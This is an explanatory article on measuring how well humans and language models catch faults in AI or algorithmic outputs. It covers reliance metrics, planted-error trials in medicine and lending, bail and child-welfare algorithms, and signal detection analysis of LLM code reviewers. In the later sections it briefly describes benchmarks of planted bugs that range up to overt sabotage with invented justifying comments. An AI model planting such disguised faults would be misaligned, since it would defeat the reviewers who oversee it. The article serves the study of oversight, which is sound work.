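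### When people answer before they see the AI's advice

In many experiments, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

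The sequence shows what each person would have answered alone, before any anchoring on the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 questions, and one of them is right each time:

| | Person switches | Person keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 40 | 20 |
| AI wrong, person right | 15 | 25 |

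- **Switch fraction** is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, here 55 percent.
- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of correct advice that the person adopts after a wrong first answer, here 67 percent (40/60).
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects after a right first answer, here 62.5 percent (25/40).

Someone who switched at random 55 percent of the time would have the same switch fraction, but would score only 55 percent on AI reliance and 45 percent on self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two relative measures to study how an AI system's biases affect reliance.

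Neither relative measure covers questions on which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Reviewers are also least likely to catch these mistakes, so a high self-reliance score doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The results may not carry over to workplaces, because reviewers there usually see the draft before forming their own answer, and because 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

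Other studies test only whether people with AI do better than people alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. That comparison omits the do-nothing baseline, which here is the AI's answer without human review.

### Errors that researchers plant

Planted errors, like those used to test CriticGPT, can also test human reviewers, as long as some of the outputs are sound. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), three people with lending experience reviewed documents that had all been forged with AI. A reviewer who rejected every document would have had a perfect score, and the study couldn't be used to estimate how often reviewers reject genuine documents.

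*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that included both kinds. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. I have added what these rates imply for the last 40 mammograms, where the suggestions alone were right 70 percent of the time.

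| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 61.7 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71.3 |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected 19.8 percent of the wrong suggestions and gave a wrong rating on 20.3 percent of the images with correct ones. At those rates, using the suggestions without review would have been more accurate. Only the very experienced group was more accurate than the suggestions alone, and only slightly. The images with wrong suggestions may have been harder, though, and a real product might be wrong less often than the suggestions in this study, which were wrong 12 times in 40.

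Warning people about AI errors may not be enough to stop them from accepting those errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

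NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors took part and about 70 percent consulted the AI recommendations. Doctors given flawed recommendations scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 73.3 percent with flawed advice and 84.9 percent with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered cases was about 23 percentage points. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measures the harm from errors in the advice, not whether doctors would do better without AI.

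### Better models, but no better work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people produce better work with a stronger model. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts. Merali randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

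On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with a model averaged 4.34. Merali also collected answers from the models alone:

| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to over 6.0 | about 4.3 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, but the grades of the people using them showed no detectable trend. People did take about 8 percent less time for each year of model progress.

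The experiment doesn't establish Merali's conclusion that people improved weak drafts and spoiled strong ones, because the models' answers came from a separate test and weren't the drafts participants saw. A participant who asked for help with one paragraph may never have received a complete answer that would have scored a 6. Saving each model's replies and grading them alongside the submitted work would show whether people spoiled good drafts or never obtained them. Either way, they lost money, since an unedited answer from one of the strongest models would usually have earned the bonus.

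The tasks were also short, and participants used a basic chatbot with limited access to tools. Merali's registry entry for a study of white-collar work lists 16 models and five professions, but the paper covers 13 models and three professions, so more results may follow.

A 2024 trial with 50 doctors found a similar gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who used a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Here too, the doctors may have rejected good advice or may never have got it from the model.

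In Merali's earlier experiment with translators, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the quality of submitted work did rise with stronger models, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. The results may differ because getting a full draft from a model is easier in translation, where the user only has to paste in the text.

### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

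A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of whether reviewers can catch wrong recommendations. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records. For children with the highest predicted risk of removal from their homes, the software marks an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

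For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs, often recording past events as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen, across 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. They overruled 43 percent of the mandatory labels that were wrong, compared with 34 percent of all mandatory labels. They were less successful with scores that were too high, except in the highest range.

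Workers paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71 percent of the calls that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58 percent. But they could have made better decisions without recognising that a particular score was wrong, because they could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer workers might depend on it more.

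These comparisons use the corrected score as the standard, but that score is also a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after investigations. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the workers were right to investigate many of the underestimated calls. The data can't show how many children they missed, because nobody visited the families whose calls they screened out.

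### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes. If a judge detains someone whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. The judge may have prevented a crime or jailed someone who would have caused no trouble.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there must release most defendants while minimising misconduct before trial (missed court dates and new arrests). They overruled 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

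Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so this gap doesn't prove the judges chose badly. A fair comparison requires estimating whether the algorithm would have done better while releasing the same number of people.

Angelova and colleagues make that comparison in three steps:

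1. They find the score cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge. This prevents a lenient judge from looking unskilled merely for releasing more people.
2. They estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that cutoff went free.
3. They subtract this estimate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive difference means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

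The second step is to estimate the missing outcomes. Within a given shift and period, the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of the defendants below some cutoff, and 11, 12 and 13 percent of those they release commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14 percent. The real data include many judges who released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extrapolation is short.

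By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points), and the other 10 percent did better. Sixty-nine percent did worse than releasing defendants at random (standard error 14.1 points). On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

This result depends on random assignment. Without it, if the researchers had assumed only that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all behaved badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

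### Knowledge and aims that a score leaves out

A reviewer who overrules a score may know something the score leaves out. A hotline worker can hear fear in a caller's voice, and a demand planner may know that a competitor is about to close. One way to test this is to compare cases with the same recorded data. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If doctors know nothing beyond the records, the admitted patients across many such pairs should need hospital treatment no more often than those sent home.

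*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks, and applies it to emergency doctors treating gastrointestinal bleeding. It found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions used information missing from a common risk score. The doctors may still be less accurate than the score overall, because they may use the recorded information less well. But the result suggests that combining their judgment with the score could be more accurate than either alone.

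Angelova and colleagues tested for private information differently. They trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the data available to the algorithm, then estimated how much misconduct those predicted decisions would have produced. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones would have, which suggests that these judges used additional information well. The weaker judges' decisions led to more, so whatever else they considered made their decisions worse. Luck could explain some of this gap, because the researchers had sorted the judges by their performance in the same cases. It can't explain all of it, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

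Additional information can also mislead. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Reviewers may also have aims that the standard doesn't measure. Hotline workers consider available resources and any recent investigation as well as the predicted risk, so a decision that departs from the score isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers can test whether other plausible aims explain such departures by scoring the same decisions against those aims. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges weren't sacrificing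 accuracy for racial fairness.

Some of a reviewer's aims, such as winning re-election, have little to do with the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm had recommended it.

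Organisations can make these explanations easier to test by having reviewers record their reason for each override before the outcome is known. If a planner cites a competitor's closure, or a judge cites a defendant's treatment for addiction, researchers can check whether overrides made for that reason tend to improve the result.

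## What each kind of failure says about the oversight

Anyone correcting an AI system with imperfect information will sometimes make wrong-direction changes, sometimes overcorrect, and sometimes undercorrect, even if their changes are the best possible size. The mix of failures also depends on how good the AI system is. We therefore can't reliably infer ignorance from wrong-direction changes, overconfidence from overcorrections, or timidity from undercorrections.

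A single failure is even less informative. Kwon and colleagues give the example of demand that exceeds the forecast during a promotion in rainy weather. The forecaster could have made an error of the same size by underestimating the promotion's effect, overestimating how much the rain would reduce demand, or missing that rain changes how customers respond to promotions.

### A corrector who sees the error imperfectly

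A simple model shows what to expect over many corrections. Let e be the change the base output needs, such as +20 when the software forecasts 100 units and the shop sells 120. Assume e is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σₑ. The corrector sees e + n, where n is independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σₙ, and changes the output by a fraction k of what they see. If e is +20, n is −6 and k is 0.5, the corrector sees +14 and adds 7 units.

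The remaining error is e − k(e + n), which equals (1 − k)e − kn. Because e and n are independent, its average square is

mean squared error = (1 − k)²σₑ² + k²σₙ²

The first term is the part of the original error that the corrector leaves in place, and the second is the noise they add. Raising k reduces one and increases the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives the size of change that minimises the total:

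best k = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₙ²)

Correcting beats doing nothing as long as k is less than twice this value.

A change goes in the wrong direction when e + n and e have opposite signs, which happens with probability

wrong-direction rate = arctan(σₙ/σₑ) / π

The fraction k doesn't appear in this formula, because making every change smaller doesn't reverse any of them.

### When the software improves and the corrector doesn't

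Suppose the corrector's noise σₙ is always 10. The software's typical error σₑ is 10 at first, and an upgrade later reduces it to 5:

| | Squared error before correction | Squared error after | Wrong direction | Overshot | Undershot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, k = 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| New software, k = 0.5 | 25 | 31.25 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| New software, k = 0.2 | 25 | 20 | 35% | 15% | 50% |

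With the old software, a quarter of the corrections move the forecast the wrong way, yet overall they halve the squared error, and no other k would do better. After the upgrade, the same corrector moves forecasts the wrong way more often, overshoots more often and makes the forecasts worse overall. Only the software has changed, so these failures don't show that the corrector has become careless or overconfident. Cutting k to 0.2 makes the corrections useful again, although just as many go the wrong way. Reitich makes a similar point about right-or-wrong answers, where a corrector with the same fix and break rates can help a weak system and harm a strong one.

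The wrong-direction rate therefore measures the corrector's information relative to the model's error. In this model it also determines the best size of change, k = cos²(π × wrong-direction rate). The best k is 0.90 if 10 percent of changes go the wrong way, 0.50 if 25 percent do, and 0.10 if 40 percent do.

Overshoots and undershoots measure calibration, or whether the size of the changes suits the quality of the information. At the best k, half of all changes undershoot, whatever the values of σₑ and σₙ. If more than half undershoot, the changes are too small, and if fewer than half do, they are too large. In Petropoulos and colleagues' study of pharmaceutical managers, only 36 percent of changes undershot or were exact, which suggests that the changes were too large.

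Chance alone can produce a high wrong-direction rate. Suppose the base error comes equally from a promotion, whose effect a planner knows exactly, and from chance. Adding that exact effect would still move a quarter of the forecasts in the wrong direction, and no planner could do better.

Another assumption of the model is that the corrector has no bias towards raising or lowering the figure. Comparing upward and downward changes tests that assumption. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* reports on the same pharmaceutical company, and its figures (2009) imply that, for forecasts one month ahead, 41 percent of increases and 33 percent of cuts were in the wrong direction. The software's forecasts were too high about as often as too low, so the experts seem to have been too ready to raise them.

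### The averaging test

Nobody knows σₑ and σₙ exactly in practice, but a simple test can show whether the changes are too large. The test is to score the base value, the corrected value and their midpoint against the outcome for each item. Using the midpoint halves every change. If the midpoint scores better than the corrected value, the changes were too large. If it also scores better than the base value, the changes contained useful information.

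In the example after the upgrade, the squared error is 25 for the base value, 31.25 for the corrected value, and 20.3 for the midpoint between them. The corrector therefore knew something useful, even though applying the corrections in full increased the error.

The test misses changes that are only slightly too large. In the model, the midpoint is more accurate than the full correction only when changes are more than a third larger than the best size. When the midpoint is less accurate, the changes may also be too small. One can check for this by extending each change by half, so that a correction from 100 to 110 becomes 115, and seeing whether accuracy improves.

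The idea of giving software and people equal weight goes back to *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). In five business forecasting situations, combining a statistical model with a manager always beat either alone, and explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. Equal weighting was meant for forecasts made independently. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that when a manager starts from the software's forecast, averaging works by reducing the manager's changes.

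In their data, the managers' forecasts after a big loss were less accurate than the software's, with an average relative error of 1.142 compared with 1. The midpoint between the two forecasts had an error of 0.965, lower than either, so the managers' changes contained useful information but were too large.

In *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, the researchers looked for the best weight instead of assuming one half, trying weights from 0 to 1 for experts in 37 countries at 12 forecasting horizons. In 89 percent of the 444 combinations of country and horizon, the best forecast gave some weight to both the software and the expert. The average weight was close to one half, so the typical expert's changes were about twice as large as they should have been.

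But countries differed widely from this average. One month ahead, it was best to give the software no weight in two countries and all the weight in two others. At four of the horizons, the best weight was lower for experts who more often changed the forecast in the wrong direction, as the noisy-corrector model predicts. The researchers chose each weight using the known outcomes, so the benefit on new forecasts would be smaller. They didn't test expert weights above 1, so they couldn't detect changes that were too small.

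### Ability and readiness to edit

Edits to code and text often have no measurable direction or size, but a similar distinction applies. A corrector may be unable to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, or may be too ready or too reluctant to edit. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of faulty outputs that the corrector edits and F the share of sound outputs that they edit. Then

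d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A higher d′ means being better at telling the outputs apart, and a lower c means being more ready to edit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to when language models decide to act.

A clinic reviewer who edits or discards 70 percent of faulty drafts and 12.5 percent of good ones has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.15, or 1.67, and a c of 0.31. A colleague who changes 24 percent of both kinds at random has a d′ of zero. A high edit rate is ambiguous without separate rates for faulty and good drafts. For example, clinicians who edited nearly every AI-drafted patient message they used may have been very willing to edit or may have received poor drafts.

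Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 language models as reviewers of chip designs. Each model judged 114 buggy modules and 114 correct ones written to the same specifications, and saw one module at a time. The models gave verdicts and made no edits, so the results cover only noticing faults. The table shows five of the models, with d′ and c calculated from Mahmud's rates:

| | Buggy modules rejected | Correct modules rejected | d′ | c |
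|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

GPT-4.1 caught more bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but only because it rejected most of what it reviewed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was about as capable as Haiku but had a much lower threshold for rejecting.

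Because z(100%) is infinite, the table uses a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for tests with few faults. Someone who catches all five planted faults is then scored as catching 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent.

### Different problems need different remedies

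A corrector who can't tell good outputs from bad needs better information or more skill, while one who edits too readily needs a higher threshold for editing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how overall accuracy can hide this difference. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that either met every stated requirement or violated one. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work.

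With no such account, the models rejected 99 percent of the faulty recommendations and 39 percent of the sound ones. With the most detailed account, they rejected 100 percent and 60 percent. Accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent because the models became more inclined to reject recommendations (c fell from −0.94 to −1.58), not because they missed more faults. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the false alarms, from 96 to 65 percent for the model most inclined to reject.

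The faults in that experiment were easy to see, so it can't show whether a detailed account would hide subtler ones. Its d′ values are also imprecise, because when models catch every faulty item, d′ depends largely on how many items there were.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) gives a rule for interpreting changes in the two rates, H and F. If both rise, the likely cause is greater readiness, but if F rises while H falls, the likely cause is lost ability. The same reasoning applies when both rates fall, as they did when Lee altered a model to stop it from giving in to users.

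A single intervention can change both a model's readiness and its ability. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, would change only readiness. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature changed both. Mahmud found that asking GPT-4.1 to reason before giving its verdict raised its accuracy from 70 to 86 percent, mostly by reducing false rejections. At the model's original d′, even the best threshold would have given only about 82 percent accuracy, so its ability probably improved too.

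### How ready a corrector should be

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the general rule, which in terms of c becomes

best c = ln(sound outputs per faulty one × cost of a needless edit / cost of a missed fault) / d′

If a fifth of the clinic's drafts are faulty, there are four good drafts for every faulty one. If missing a fault is as bad as making a needless edit, the best c for the reviewer is ln(4)/1.67, or 0.83. Their actual c is 0.31, so they edit too readily. If missing a fault is four times as bad as a needless edit, the best c is 0, and the same reviewer is too reluctant to edit.

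If better software reduces the faulty share to 5 percent and the two mistakes are again equally harmful, the best c rises to 1.76. A reviewer who adopted it would catch only 18 percent of the faults. Catching more would require so many needless edits that total harm would rise, so the low catch rate would only look like negligence. If the missed faults could injure patients, missing one would be far worse than making a needless edit, and such a low catch rate would be indefensible.

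### Planted faults and clean items

To calculate H and F, an evaluator needs outputs whose quality is already known. The evaluator can mix planted faults and confirmed clean items into a reviewer's normal work, then use the faults to calculate H and the clean items to calculate F. For clean items, Peh and colleagues choose true but surprising statements, which an overly suspicious reviewer is likely to change.

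Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used this method in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. The cases had fictitious names and records, and the researchers kept them out of the official results. No radiologist reported recognising any of the added cases.

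A test with planted faults also has to check whether reviewers notice the right fault. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of Mahmud's buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41 percent. A test of corrections similarly has to check whether the edit removes the planted fault.

The labels need checking too. Mahmud found that six modules labeled as buggy worked correctly and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation software. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed.

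If reviewers can use AI during the test, the test may measure the AI's ability instead of theirs. When Peh and colleagues gave their model the source material and a draft containing errors, it corrected all the errors in every run, so a reviewer could have passed by pasting the task into the model.

### When faults are rare

People miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans and colleagues inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' routine work, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12 percent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in routine work and 27 percent in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

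These figures imply that c fell from 0.16 in routine work to −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists were more willing to report cancer when it was common. d′ also appears to have risen, from 1.4 to 1.8, but the session differed from clinical work in other ways. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Making targets rare made people much more reluctant to report them but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell whether a target was present. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

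A test in which half the items are faulty can therefore overstate how many faults the same reviewers catch at work. Combining d′ from the test with F from routine work can still give too high an estimate. For Evans and colleagues' radiologists, it would predict a catch rate of 83 percent in routine work, when the real figure was 70 percent. Planting faults at their natural rate is more reliable but slow. Even after nine months, there were only 50 cancers to measure the miss rate from, so its 95 percent interval was roughly 17 to 43 percent.

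Planting more faults may change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each item whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. By contrast with Caruso's finding, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards, but also produced more false alarms. An organisation could use such bursts to make reviewers more alert, but should then measure their normal performance separately.

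### When reviewers can recognise the plants

Planted faults that are easier to spot than real ones make reviewers look better than they are. Mahmud compared the two on 42 chip designs. The planted bugs changed a single operator, while the real ones were mistakes language models had made when writing the code. The 12 reviewer models together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. Their false-alarm rate barely changed, because both tests used the same correct versions.

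*BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted bugs in machine-learning code by realism. From least to most realistic, they range from overt sabotage, with invented comments to justify it, to bugs that resemble honest mistakes, such as outputting the order of sorted items where the program needs each item's rank.

The way an error is planted in a draft can also reveal it. When Peh and colleagues told their model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt. They now have software insert errors after the model replies, using kinds that are common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support.

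Evaluators can test whether planted faults are recognisable by asking judges to tell them from real ones. *WitnessGym* (2026) matched 700 injected bugs with 700 historical bugs of similar size from the same projects, and had two language models try to pick out the real ones. It also added obvious clues to 100 of the injected bugs to check that the models could notice such clues. It concluded that the injected bugs resembled historical ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* ran a similar test with experienced Python programmers and found no evidence that they could reliably tell injected bugs from natural ones.

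### Competing explanations and how to separate them

| Failure pattern | Competing explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Many wrong-direction changes | Poor information; better software that leaves smaller errors; a bias towards raising or lowering | Track the rate alongside the software's error, and compare upward with downward changes |
| Many overshoots | Changes too large for the information; correcting for something the software already includes; aiming for a safety margin | Score the midpoint; check what the software includes; score against the corrector's stated aim |
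| Many undershoots | Sensible caution; anchoring on the draft; seeing only part of the fault | Extend each change by half; have some correctors answer before seeing the draft; ask them to list the faults |
| Faulty outputs left unchanged | Inability to see the faults; reluctance to edit; faults too rare to expect | Use planted faults and clean items to calculate d′ and c, then vary how common the faults are |
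| Sound outputs edited | Inability to tell them from faulty ones; too much readiness to edit; harmless changes of style | Compare edit rates on planted faults and clean items, and have blinded judges score the edits |
| Few edits of any kind | Good drafts; inattentive reviewers | Have independent experts score a random sample of drafts, and add planted faults |
| Planted faults caught, real ones missed | Recognisable plants; real faults that are harder or rarer | Ask judges to tell planted faults from real ones, and match the two for difficulty and frequency |
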